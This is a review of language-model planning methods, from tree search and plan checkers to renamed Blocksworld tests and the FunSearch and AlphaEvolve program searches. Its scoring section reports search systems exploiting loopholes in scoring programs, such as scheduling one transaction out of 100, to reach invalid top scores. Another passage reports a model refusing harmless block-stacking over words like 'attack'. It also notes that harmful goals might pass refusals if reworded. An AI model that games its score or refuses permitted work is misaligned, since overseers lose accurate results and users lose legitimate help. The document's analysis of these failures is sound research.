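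With GPT-3.5 on 100 questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, LATS answered 63% correctly. The same agent without search answered 32% correctly in one attempt and 42% with the best of 250 independent attempts. The setup helped all these methods considerably, because the environment provided feedback on whether each answer was correct and the planner could try again. This feedback on final answers was of limited use without guidance during the search, since removing the model's scores for unfinished attempts cut LATS's result from 63% to 37%.

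On 50 shopping tasks, LATS bought a product that met every requirement 38% of the time, compared with 28% for one attempt without search and 32% for the best of 30 attempts. The average score, which gives partial credit for each requirement met, rose much more, from 53.8 for one attempt to 75.9 for LATS. A model that other researchers had trained on the shop had a lower average score, 67.5, but met every requirement 45% of the time. The partial credit may have steered LATS towards products that were nearly right.

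To give LATS a new goal, a developer has to change the instruction, the prompt that scores unfinished attempts, and the environment's reward. If a shopper wants the cheapest suitable product but the reward still only counts matching features, LATS will stop at the first product that matches, whatever its price. The developer should also delete the notes on past failures, since they contain advice about the old goal.

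LATS also has to be able to undo its actions. In a simulated shop it can return to an earlier page by restoring that page's text, but in a real shop each simulation that ended in a purchase would place an order, so 30 simulations could place up to 30 orders. Zhou and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation, though they think many real tasks allow such resets.

### Values for a single way of winning

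*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner whose goal is mostly in its weights, whereas in RAP and LATS most of the goal is in text or code. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a 2.7-billion-parameter network on written records of chess, Chess960 (chess with shuffled starting positions), Connect Four and Hex. The network has the same design as a language model but was not trained on ordinary prose. Given a position, it can list the legal moves, predict the position after a move and estimate the chance of winning with each move. To train the chess estimates, the researchers converted evaluations from Stockfish, a leading chess program, into win probabilities and used them as labels.

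MCTS raised the network's estimated chess rating from 2923 without search to 2988 with 100 simulations per move and 3209 with 2,000. The 286-point gap means that the network with 2,000 simulations should score about 84% in a match against the network without search. These ratings are rough because the researchers set the scale using ratings from fast games, while the planner took about 12 minutes per move with 2,000 simulations.

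The network handles new positions well, since almost none of those it encountered between moves 20 and 50 were in its training data. A user can switch between the four games by editing the first lines of the input, but adding a new winning condition would require new training data, labelled by a program that already plays for that goal.

King of the Hill, for example, is a chess variant in which a player can also win by moving the king to one of the four central squares. A developer could add a few lines of code that recognise this win, and the search would then find such wins when they were only a few moves away. When they were further away, the network would still rate moving the king towards the centre as a blunder, because in ordinary chess it usually is. The part of the network that predicts the next position would remain useful because pieces move in the same way in both games.

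Other planners keep the rules and the goal in a program written by a language model. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach and colleagues, 2025), a model translates a game's written rules into Python, and MCTS searches over the resulting program. The version in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) has a separate function for the payoffs, so the goal can be changed by rewriting that function, with no training. But the usual check on such programs can miss a rare rule, as Aguilar Martín (2026) found in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*. In one small board game, a tiebreak on material decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent planners. A program written without this rule matched the true game on every move in a sample of random games. Because the rule was part of the definition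 of winning, the program's planner competently pursued a slightly wrong goal, and it scored 40.4% against a planner with the true rules, when an even match would have given 49.5%. A sample of 100 random games has an 8% chance of containing no game decided by such a rule, and a 90% chance if the rule decides only 0.1% of games. More examples didn't repair the program, because the GPT-5 models that wrote it encoded the rules they were given and never worked out the missing one.

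### Actions that never enter the tree

The board-game planner considers every legal move, and RAP does the same in Blocksworld. This is impossible when an action can be any sentence, so the program samples a fixed number of actions at each node. If it samples four and the necessary action has a probability of 0.05, that action appears with probability

$$1 - 0.95^4 = 0.185$$

If a plan needs five such actions in a row, the tree contains all of them with probability $0.185^5$, or about 0.02%. With the same model, search program and number of samples, the probability is 72% for a goal whose five necessary actions each have a probability of 0.5 per sample.

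Even 10,000 passes won't add a missing action, because RAP samples a node's actions once and chooses among them on every later visit. The developer has to widen the tree instead. For an even chance of including all five actions in the example, the program would have to sample about 40 per node, which makes each expansion take ten times as much computation. Adding the new goal to the proposer's prompt takes much less computation, if it raises the probability of the necessary actions.

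Zhou and colleagues varied the number of samples per node in LATS on the Wikipedia questions. It answered 58% correctly with three samples, 63% with five and 65% with ten. The trend fits the arithmetic, but differences this small on 100 questions could be due to chance.

The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent and that the model's probabilities are the only obstacle. Zhu, Tang and Yue (2026), in *SYMPHONY*, argue that repeated samples from one model tend to follow the same line of reasoning, which fills the tree with near-duplicates. Their planner draws actions from several different models, and they report that this produced more distinct branches and better accuracy. Suppose a second model gives the necessary action a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.05. Two samples from each model then include it 56% of the time, compared with 18.5% for four samples from the first.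 This works only if the models miss different actions, and models trained on much the same text may miss many of the same ones.

### Multiplying the exploration bonus by the prior

An action in the tree can still go untried. UCT tries every action at a node at least once, because the bonus for an untried action is infinite. That is wasteful in chess, where a position often has about 30 legal moves and most of them are bad. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, used a variant called PUCT, as does the board-game planner. In its usual form it picks the action with the highest value of

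$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $P(a \mid s)$ is the prior probability of the action and $c$ sets the weight of exploration. If all actions score equally well, UCT visits them equally often, but PUCT visits them roughly in proportion to the prior. With 100 visits and four actions whose priors are 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, UCT gives each about 25 visits, and PUCT gives them about 60, 25, 10 and 5.

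The prior matters even more for an action the program has never tried. Suppose $c = 1$, the favourite action has a prior of 0.9 and an average score of 0.5, and the program gives untried actions a score of 0. It first tries an action with a prior of 0.05 after about 130 visits, and one with a prior of 0.001 after about 250,000. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 16 to 128 simulations as typical for maths problems, so the program may never try an improbable action. The paper names two language-model planners, PG-TD and rStar, that add the model's prior to the selection rule in a similar way.

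Schultz and colleagues limit this effect by mixing two distributions. They spread 95% of the prior over the five moves with the highest estimated chance of winning, and the other 5% evenly over all legal moves:

$$P(a \mid s) = 0.95\,\pi_{\text{top 5}}(a \mid s) + \frac{0.05}{\text{number of legal moves}}$$

Every legal move keeps some chance of a visit, but with 30 legal moves, a move outside the top five gets a prior of only 0.17%. The prior comes from the same win estimates that score the positions, so the goal of ordinary chess affects both which moves the search tries and how it scores them. In King of the Hill, the planner would rarely try walking its king to the center and would score it badly when it did. If a developer replaced only the position scores, the search would still spend most of its visits on moves that are good in ordinary chess.

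PUCT with a language model's own prior is easier to redirect to a new goal, because that prior depends on the prompt. Stating that goal in the prompt can shift visits to other actions without any training, if the model can infer what the goal requires.

### Tree search and models that reason at length

Wei and colleagues' survey finds the clearest benefits in maths and programming, where a program can check the final answer. Papers in those fields often report gains of 10% to 40% over a single answer written without search. For open-ended tasks that nobody can check, the gain over a good single answer is usually marginal. If a developer replaces a goal that had a checker with one that has only a weak reward model, taking a few samples and ranking them simply may therefore work better than search.

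It is less clear whether developers still run this kind of search around models trained to reason at length, and the survey doesn't settle the question. Research on it continues. Zhu and colleagues published their planner in 2026, but the large models they used, GPT-4, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3, are not specialised reasoning models. A reasoning model already tries steps, checks them and backtracks within a single answer, so an outer tree may repeat much of that work. Wei and colleagues add that strong models tend to overthink easy questions, which further increases the computation that search requires.

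They also describe using tree search to produce good solutions and then training a model on them. Schultz and colleagues did something similar with their board-game network. They wrote out search trees as text, with positions labelled by engines such as Stockfish, and trained the network to produce a whole tree and a final move in one go. No outside program ran the search, and the network played better when it wrote larger trees.

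Training the network to do the search itself puts both the search and its goal into the weights. When an outside program runs the search, a developer can replace the scoring function without changing the network. With the trained version, the user can set the depth and breadth of the tree in the prompt, but the numbers the network writes beside each move are still its estimates of the chance of winning an ordinary game.

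## Blocksworld with a plan checker, and with every name changed

Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle on which Hao and colleagues tested RAP, is useful for studying language-model planners because a short program can check any plan exactly. Researchers can also use it to test the prior by replacing every name in a problem with an unrelated word, which leaves the goal, the rules and the correct plans the same. If a planner then does worse, the wording must be the cause, because the puzzle is no harder.

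### How a checker tests a plan

A Blocksworld state is a list of facts about which blocks are on the table, which block is on which, which blocks are clear (with nothing on top), and whether the hand is empty or holding a block. The four actions are picking up a block from the table, putting it down, stacking it on another block, and unstacking it. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For example, the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and the block is clear and on the table.

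A goal is also a list of facts, and it can leave most of the table unspecified. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, a set of planning tests for language models, give an example with four blocks. The red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The shortest plan has four actions:

1. Unstack the yellow block from the orange block.
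2. Put down the yellow block.
3. Pick up the orange block.
4. Stack the orange block on the red block.

A program called VAL checks plans like this one. It starts with the set $s$ of facts that are true at the beginning and goes through the actions in order. If any precondition of action $a$ is missing from $s$, it rejects the plan and reports which one. Otherwise it removes the facts that the action makes false and adds those that it makes true:

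$$s' = \big(s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)\big) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

VAL accepts the plan if the final set contains every fact in the goal. GPT-4's plan for this problem unnecessarily moved the red block to the table, but VAL accepted it because the extra actions broke no rule.

PlanBench generates the model's prompt from the same problem file that VAL reads, so editing the goal in that file changes it for both the model and VAL. This avoids the mismatch that can occur in Tree of Thoughts when only one prompt gets the new target.

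GPT-4 was still sensitive to how the goal was written. In one test, Valmeekam and colleagues showed it a problem with a correct plan, then gave it the same problem again with the goal's conditions in a different order. It only had to copy the plan, but it was right just 77% of the time.

### Sending the errors back to the model

A checker can do more than accept or reject a plan, because its error messages can go into the next prompt. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that language models cannot reliably make or check plans alone, but that their guesses are useful to a system with sound checkers. Their design, LLM-Modulo, runs as follows:

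1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. Converters, which can also be language models, put the plan into the format that each critic needs.
3. Hard critics such as VAL test whether the plan is correct. Soft critics judge its style or how well it suits the user's preferences.
4. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt and the model tries again.
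5. The loop ends when all the hard critics accept a plan or the rounds run out.

The feedback can be "try again", one error, a full list of errors or a suggested repair. Each failure changes the prompt, and therefore the prior for the next attempt, unlike in repeated sampling. A developer can add a requirement, such as a spending limit, by adding a critic. Any plan the loop returns has passed the hard critics, but the loop returns nothing if the model never proposes a plan that passes.

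Kambhampati and colleagues object to using the model as its own hard critic. In their graph-colouring experiments, GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers than when it gave a single answer, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and moved on to wrong ones. They also found that its criticisms of Game of 24 solutions were often mistaken, which is a further reason to doubt the evaluator in the original Tree of Thoughts.

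Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had already tried the loop with GPT-4 and VAL in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. They took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed from each of three sets and allowed up to 15 rounds of feedback. One of the sets was Logistics, a puzzle about moving packages by truck and plane.

| Problems | Solved at first attempt | Earlier failures solved with the loop | Average rounds when solved |
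|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34% | 82% | 3.7 |
| Logistics | 14% | 70% | 3.3 |
| Blocksworld with new names | 4% | 10% | 7.0 |

Because the loop ran only on earlier failures, its overall success rate would be higher than the figures in the third column. If the 50 problems were typical, GPT-4 with the loop would solve about 88% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 14% of the renamed ones. The researchers report no run in which GPT-4 tried again without the error messages, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the messages and how much from the extra attempts.

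Even with a perfect checker, results depend heavily on the model proposing the plans. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues ran the loop with two of OpenAI's early reasoning models on 110 larger problems, each needing at least 20 actions. The stronger model, o1-preview, solved 24% alone and 98% within seven rounds, at less than three times the cost of running it alone. The weaker o1-mini solved about 1% alone and 10% with the loop, which the researchers stopped after four rounds because its score was no longer improving much.

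### The same puzzle in other words

The renamed puzzle is called Mystery Blocksworld. It replaces the terms as follows, and the coloured blocks become objects a, b, c and d.

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| pick up | attack |
| put down | succumb |
| stack | overcome |
| unstack | feast |
| is on | craves |
| is clear | province |
| is on the table | planet |
| hand is empty | harmony |
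| is holding | pain |

The prompt gives the preconditions and effects of every action in these words, so it contains everything needed to solve the problem. In the earlier example, the goal becomes "object c craves object a", and the correct plan is to feast d from c, succumb d, attack c and overcome c from a.

GPT-4 had solved this problem in its ordinary wording. With the new names, its plan began with "feast a from b", "succumb a" and "attack d". These mean unstacking the red block, putting it down and then picking up the yellow block from the table, but the yellow block was still on the orange one.

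A conventional planning program does equally well whether or not the names are changed, because it uses only the structure of the problem. Drew McDermott introduced renamed problems to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did this.

Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems without a worked example, but only one of the 600 renamed versions. With one worked example in the prompt, it solved 206 ordinary problems and 26 renamed ones. When they replaced the names with random strings of letters and digits, GPT-4 solved 12 with an example and none without. Misleading words can't be the whole explanation for the drop, since GPT-4 did no better with meaningless ones.

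The researchers set GPT-4 to take its most probable token at each step, so these scores show how often that one answer was correct. They don't measure coverage directly, because correct plans may have had a reasonable probability without ever being the first choice.

Another experiment tested whether GPT-4's wrong plans were close to correct ones. It used LPG, a conventional planner that starts from a faulty plan and repairs it. On ordinary problems, LPG needed an average of 15.8 search steps when it started from an empty plan and 8.9 when it started from GPT-4's. On the renamed problems, it needed 16.1 steps when it started from GPT-4's plans, slightly more than from an empty plan, so the plans no longer gave it any useful guidance.

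The renamed puzzle is probably harder for people too, because they would have to remember what "province" and "harmony" stand for. The same study found that 39 of 50 people solved an ordinary Blocksworld problem, but it gives no human results for the renamed version. The drop in GPT-4's score therefore measures everything familiar words contribute, including help keeping track of the facts.

The loop's poor result on renamed problems should be interpreted with some caution. In the one full run that Valmeekam and colleagues print, GPT-4 proposed six plans for the problem above, and VAL rejected each with a specific error. The last four actions of the sixth plan were the correct plan, but the four before them had put the blue block on the red one, which blocked the final step. GPT-4 then answered that the goal was impossible and repeated that answer until the rounds ran out.

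The prompt for that run also has a mistake in its rule for "overcome". The rule lists "pain" as becoming both true and false, and it omits that the stacked object becomes "province". If all the renamed runs used this prompt, the 10% may be too low. The prompts printed for the first-attempt tests have the correct rule, so the mistake doesn't explain the fall from 210 solved problems to one.

### From o1 to current models

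Reasoning models narrowed the gap. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested o1-preview a week after its release. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. Of the earlier models they tested, the best had solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, and none had reached 5% on the renamed ones.

With random strings for names, o1-preview solved 37.3% of the problems. The researchers made this version partly because Mystery Blocksworld was already public and could have been in the training data. They also changed the prompt format, so the lower score may not be due to the strings alone. On a separate set with random strings, o1-preview wrongly labeled 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible, a mistake it never made with ordinary names.

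GPT-4 improved little when its prompt explained how to translate the renamed problems back into ordinary Blocksworld, solving only 10% of them. It could translate between equivalent descriptions and solve about a third of the ordinary problems, so it should have scored much higher by combining the two skills. An amortized policy can fail this way because it doesn't necessarily apply what it has learned when it has to translate first.

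Specialised training can strengthen the dependence on familiar names. The model in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) learned to write Blocksworld plans from examples, then scored 0% on a renamed version that was not in its training data. It tended to write the original Blocksworld actions instead of the renamed ones in the prompt.

The most recent results come from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp have since updated with models from 2026. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem, without tools, and the validator VAL checked the plans. In the renamed versions, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects.

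| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

The best conventional planner solved 234 with either wording. On the 45 Blocksworld problems alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 34 to 31, while Gemini 3 Pro rose from 35 to 39. Each model attempted each problem only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

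Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight disguised domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure. For example, it noticed that one set of rules described pushing boxes around a grid. It never identified the other four. If it depended on recognition, it should have lost more problems in those four. The published scores add up to a drop from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others, a loss of seven problems in each group.

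The new names still made the problems harder for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote much longer reasoning for them and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. A planner with a lower limit might therefore lose more than 6%.

In Blocksworld, the model often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This wastes actions when some blocks are already in place, but it works for any goal arrangement. A model that has learned a procedure like this can plan for a new goal without having seen a similar one.

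### Altered rules and improbable answers

Renaming preserves the structure of a task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) changed the structure slightly by altering a usual assumption of a familiar task. One such change is to add numbers in base 9, where 5 + 6 = 12. The method of addition is the same, but most of the sums a model has read are in base 10. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes the idea with a function $f_w$, where $f$ is the task, which the test keeps, and $w$ is the set of assumptions about the world, which the test changes.

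The survey counts 11 such tasks and lists GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 among the models. The models did substantially worse on the altered versions, whether or not the prompt asked them to reason step by step. But they mostly scored above chance, so some of the ability carried over.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* also included separate questions to check whether the models understood the altered assumptions. GPT-4 usually answered these well, so misunderstanding the instructions can't fully explain its lower scores. It could often state the new rule correctly and still fail to apply it. Asking a model to explain its new goal after a goal swap is therefore a weak test of whether it can pursue that goal.

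*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) offers an explanation based on the fact that these models are trained to predict the next word. It found that they are less accurate when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text, even if the task has a fixed rule. One of its tasks is decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so that "stay" becomes "fgnl". The rule is the same whether the message is an ordinary sentence or an odd one.

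A simple calculation shows how the prior could interfere. Suppose a model reads the cipher imperfectly and combines what it has read, $x$, with the prior probability $\pi(y)$ of each possible answer $y$:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,\pi(y)$$

When the evidence favours the right word over a wrong one by 20 to 1, the model is right 95% of the time if the two words are equally common, but only 17% of the time if the wrong word is 100 times as common in that position. If a clearer reading of the cipher raised the evidence to 10,000 to 1, the model would be right 99% of the time despite the same prior.

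This would also account for the results on renamed Blocksworld. "Stack the orange block on the red block" is likely to follow a Blocksworld problem, while "overcome object c from object a" is unlikely in almost any text. Longer reasoning may help by strengthening the evidence from the rules, which would fit Gemini's extra effort on renamed problems. These two studies tested models from 2023, so the size of their effects is weak evidence about current models.

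### What a smaller gap would show

A smaller gap is good evidence that a model can work from the rules and goal in its prompt without relying on familiar words. It means a developer can describe a goal in formal code or a company's own jargon and still get competent plans.

The model's basic skill may have changed little, because small differences in accuracy per action produce large differences in the number of problems solved. A model that gets each action right 99% of the time completes 82% of 20-action plans, while one that is right 90% of the time completes only 12%. A modest improvement on renamed actions could therefore close most of a large gap between the original and renamed problems. The gap can also close because a model was trained on renamed problems, or because it recognises the original puzzle and translates it, which would fail for a goal with no familiar equivalent.

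Even if the model scored equally well with the new names, it might still not pursue a different goal equally well, because renaming changes only how the goal is described. Changing the target from 24 to 42 changes which answers are correct but keeps the words familiar. A stronger test would combine unfamiliar names with a new kind of goal and altered rules. For example, the model might have to rebuild a stack without lifting any block twice, with random strings for all the names. If it scored about as well on this problem as on the same problem in ordinary words, and a search program confirmed that the new problem was no harder than the old one, its ability would look much less tied to particular goals.

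These tests also reveal little about a model's willingness to pursue a goal, since it has little reason to refuse to stack blocks. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro refused. Valmeekam and colleagues have no score for it on Mystery Blocksworld because it declined to answer on the grounds that a reply would be harmful. It presumably reacted to words such as "attack" and "pain", since the task was still to stack toy blocks. If a model's refusals depend on wording, somebody could also get it to plan for a harmful goal by describing that goal in harmless terms, which would be a more serious failure.

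## Searching for programs against a supplied score: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

VAL can only accept or reject a Blocksworld plan, but many goals are a matter of degree. An engineer may want the tightest packing of parts in a box, or a mathematician may want the smallest set with a certain property. FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, handle such goals by having a language model write programs, which a scoring program runs and grades. A user changes the goal by replacing the scoring program and describing the new problem in the prompt. Work with AlphaEvolve is the strongest evidence so far that changing the goal can be easy.

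### How the search works

Both systems repeat the same loop:

1. The user supplies a scoring program and one or more simple starting programs.
2. The system selects some of the best-scoring programs so far and puts them in the model's prompt.
3. The model writes a changed version.
4. The scoring program runs the new version and gives it a number.
5. If the number is high, the new version joins the pool that supplies later prompts.

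The scoring program is a verifier that returns a grade instead of a pass or fail. Unlike repeated sampling, the loop lets each attempt build on earlier successes.

FunSearch changes a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and uses millions of samples from small models. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. AlphaEvolve changes whole files of up to hundreds of lines. It needs only thousands of samples, uses stronger models and puts more information in the prompt. It also improved a result on the kissing number problem, which asks how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size, by finding an arrangement of 593 balls in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record.

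In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly used AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode, where the model writes a program to search for the answer instead of writing the answer itself. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer found so far, and its score is that of the best answer it finds. One call to the model can therefore produce a program that tests millions of candidate answers.

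In search mode, the model's prior has to cover optimizers rather than answers. One record-breaking answer was a function made of 50,000 steps, and no model would write all 50,000 numbers correctly in any practical number of attempts. The model only had to write a good optimizer, and its training text probably contained plenty of examples. Much the same optimizer can serve many goals because the score determines which changes it keeps. In Millidge's terms, the model is an amortized system that writes a direct optimizer.

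### One system and 67 goals

Georgiev and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Preparing a new problem usually took a few hours at most. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on it in several.

In one improvement, AlphaEvolve packed 11 unit cubes into a larger cube with a side length of 2.895, down from 2.912. Another problem is to find seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius that all touch one another. Other researchers had already found two solutions, which took about four months and one month of computing time. AlphaEvolve found a near-perfect numerical solution in two hours, though turning it into a proof would take further work.

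Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which values would satisfy an inequality about polynomials, and they wrote a scoring program to confirm it. AlphaEvolve followed that score rather than the answer they expected, and it found that more values were possible. The researchers had overlooked the effect of a condition in the problem, that the roots of each polynomial add up to zero.

AlphaEvolve also failed on some problems with known solutions. One is to find how many differences a set can have compared with its sums. A construction by mathematicians gives an exponent of 1.2715, but AlphaEvolve reached only about 1.21 in a few hours without hints. It also found no counterexample to several famous conjectures, which is hard to interpret because the conjectures may be true.

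The choice of score also mattered. For the cylinders, the obvious score is the number of pairs that touch, but almost every small change leaves that number the same, so the score doesn't show whether the search is getting closer. Georgiev and colleagues found that a score based on the distances between cylinders, which gives credit for near misses, worked better and faster. They report that AlphaEvolve does best when small improvements lead smoothly towards a good answer, and that it sometimes does poorly otherwise.

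The language model's ability also limited which goals AlphaEvolve could reach. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still beat the best published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding new combinations of standard ideas but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

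AlphaEvolve's results on these 67 problems are strong evidence that one system can pursue many goals without retraining. But the problems are less varied than one might expect from 67, because all are mathematical and most involve finding an object that scores well on some quantity, which is what AlphaEvolve was built to do. The users also rewrote the prompt for each problem, so they changed the goal for both the proposer and the evaluator.

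### Goals that appear only in the score

In a few experiments, Georgiev and colleagues left the real goal out of the prompt. One concerned the prime number theorem, which describes how common prime numbers are. A suitable function gives a lower bound on a quantity whose true value is 1. The prompt asked the model to maximize a hidden score related to number theory, and to look for a pattern in the best function so far. The model identified the Möbius function, a standard tool for studying primes, as important. The search reached a bound of 0.938, but mathematicians had reached 0.9926 with the same method.

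In another experiment, the researchers asked only for 100 lists of numbers in the prompt. The scoring program treated each list as a description of a network and measured how few triangles the network contained for its number of links. After the researchers corrected a fault in the score, the search came close to the best possible answer for every density of links. A planner can therefore make good progress on a goal the model has never read, because the scores show which programs to build on.

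The search is faster when the model recognises the problem. For a well-known inequality about Fourier transforms, the model guessed immediately or within two rounds that the best function was a bell curve. It apparently remembered the result, since ordinary optimization would have produced only a list of numbers shaped like a bell curve.

The model did not seem to recognise a less familiar form of another solved problem, the Hardy-Littlewood maximal inequality. AlphaEvolve reached 1.508 in search mode and 1.533 in a separate set-up with hints from the literature, while the best possible value is about 1.5675. This problem is also harder, because the obvious candidate functions aren't optimal, so lack of recognition may not fully explain the shortfall. Still, the contrast suggests that some of the system's apparent success with new goals comes from memorised solutions.

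### Loopholes in scoring programs

Replacing a scoring program is easy, but every new one can contain new mistakes. Reward hacking therefore affects exact programs as well as learned reward models.

Georgiev and colleagues first tried a problem that involved finding a function with certain averages. Their scoring program estimated these averages by checking the function at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions that made the estimates wrong, so the functions received impossibly high scores. The researchers later avoided this on similar problems by allowing only functions made of flat steps of equal width, whose averages a program can calculate reliably.

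The fault in the triangle experiment was harder to see. The scoring program plotted a point for each of the 100 networks, joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. Parts of the true boundary bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on the same bulge passes below the boundary, through values that no network can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of these bulges as possible, and its score beat the theoretical optimum. Georgiev and colleagues noticed only because they already knew the optimum. They replaced the straight lines with lines that could never pass below the true boundary.

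Most users won't have a known answer to compare with. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, tested three systems similar to AlphaEvolve, each with 40 runs of 200 steps. One task was to schedule 100 database transactions to finish as soon as possible. The scoring program checked that the schedule didn't repeat a transaction, but not that it included all 100. The best program from a system called AdaEvolve scheduled only one transaction. It scored 21,277, about four times any earlier result, and the scoring program marked it as valid.

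The trick appeared in two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs, so a researcher would see it 5% of the time with one run and 44% of the time with ten. The trick also distorted the comparison between systems. AdaEvolve had the highest average score per run, 4,766, against 4,255 and 4,229 for the others. If the two runs that used the trick each scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

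A partial exploit is harder to notice than an absurd one. The best program from OpenEvolve, another of the three systems, skipped about 45 of the 100 transactions in one set but scheduled all of them in two other sets. Its score of 4,973 looks like an ordinary improvement on the 4,386 that EvoX, the third system, achieved while scheduling every transaction.

A mistake in the goal caused the problem in all these cases, and a better search makes such mistakes more likely to matter. After changing the goal, a developer should read the winning programs as well as their scores, and run the scoring program on deliberately bad answers. Testing it on an empty schedule or one with a single transaction would have exposed this fault before the search began.

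### What expert hints add

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem's field wrote the prompt.

In one experiment, the researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a small Nikodym set in a grid of $q \times q$ points. A set is Nikodym if every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points growing roughly as $q \log q$. The researchers then told it that sets leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ points were possible, without explaining how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets for which the number of points left out grew at this faster rate, and it eventually matched the figure in the hint. Ignoring constant factors, $q^{3/2}$ is about 11 times $q \log q$ when $q = 10{,}201$. The model must have been able to write these constructions before the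 hint, but it was unlikely to do so until it was told that more points could be left out.

Other goals needed more specific help. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to $n$, and the goal is to minimize the square of the set's size, divided by $n$. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record of 2.6571 without advice. When Georgiev and colleagues gave it working code for a known family of such sets, it reached 2.6390. This is a real discovery, but much of the credit belongs to the person who chose the code.

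A hint can also restrict the search. One problem asks for a long sequence of +1s and −1s where the sum of evenly spaced terms, such as every third term from the third onwards, never goes above 2 or below −2. AlphaEvolve reached a length of 200 without hints, and 380 in the same time when advised to make the sequence multiplicative, or nearly so. In a multiplicative sequence, term 15, for example, equals term 3 times term 5. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms, but the longest exactly multiplicative one has only 344, so the advice probably led the search away from the best answer even though it quickly improved the result.

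Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested the effect of hints on ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, using the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square with the largest possible total radius. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt gives the best known total, suggests circles of different sizes and recommends an optimization library. The system reached the best known total in all three runs with these hints, and in one of three runs with a prompt that stated little more than the problem. This is weak evidence by itself, because if the prompts were equally good and four of the six runs succeeded, all three runs with hints would succeed one time in five by chance.

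The same hints made two simpler search methods worse, reducing one total from 2.632 to 2.626 and the other from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct that system's usual mistakes. A prompt that works well for one planner may therefore not suit another with the same goal.

### Simple search methods at $20 a problem

Gideoni and colleagues also tested how much of the success comes from the evolutionary search. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on. All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same minimal prompts, with a budget of $20 per problem.

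The first method is best-of-N sampling from a single prompt. In the second, the model writes 20 programs, then writes 20 more in each later round from prompts that each include three programs from the previous round. After ten rounds, it starts again. The planner picks the three programs at random from those that ran without errors, regardless of score. The prompt also includes their scores, so the model can still compare them.

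Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems and tied with it on two others. The sequential method beat ShinkaEvolve on four and tied with it on two. The table shows five of the problems. Higher is better in every row.

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
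| Smallest triangle among 11 points | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
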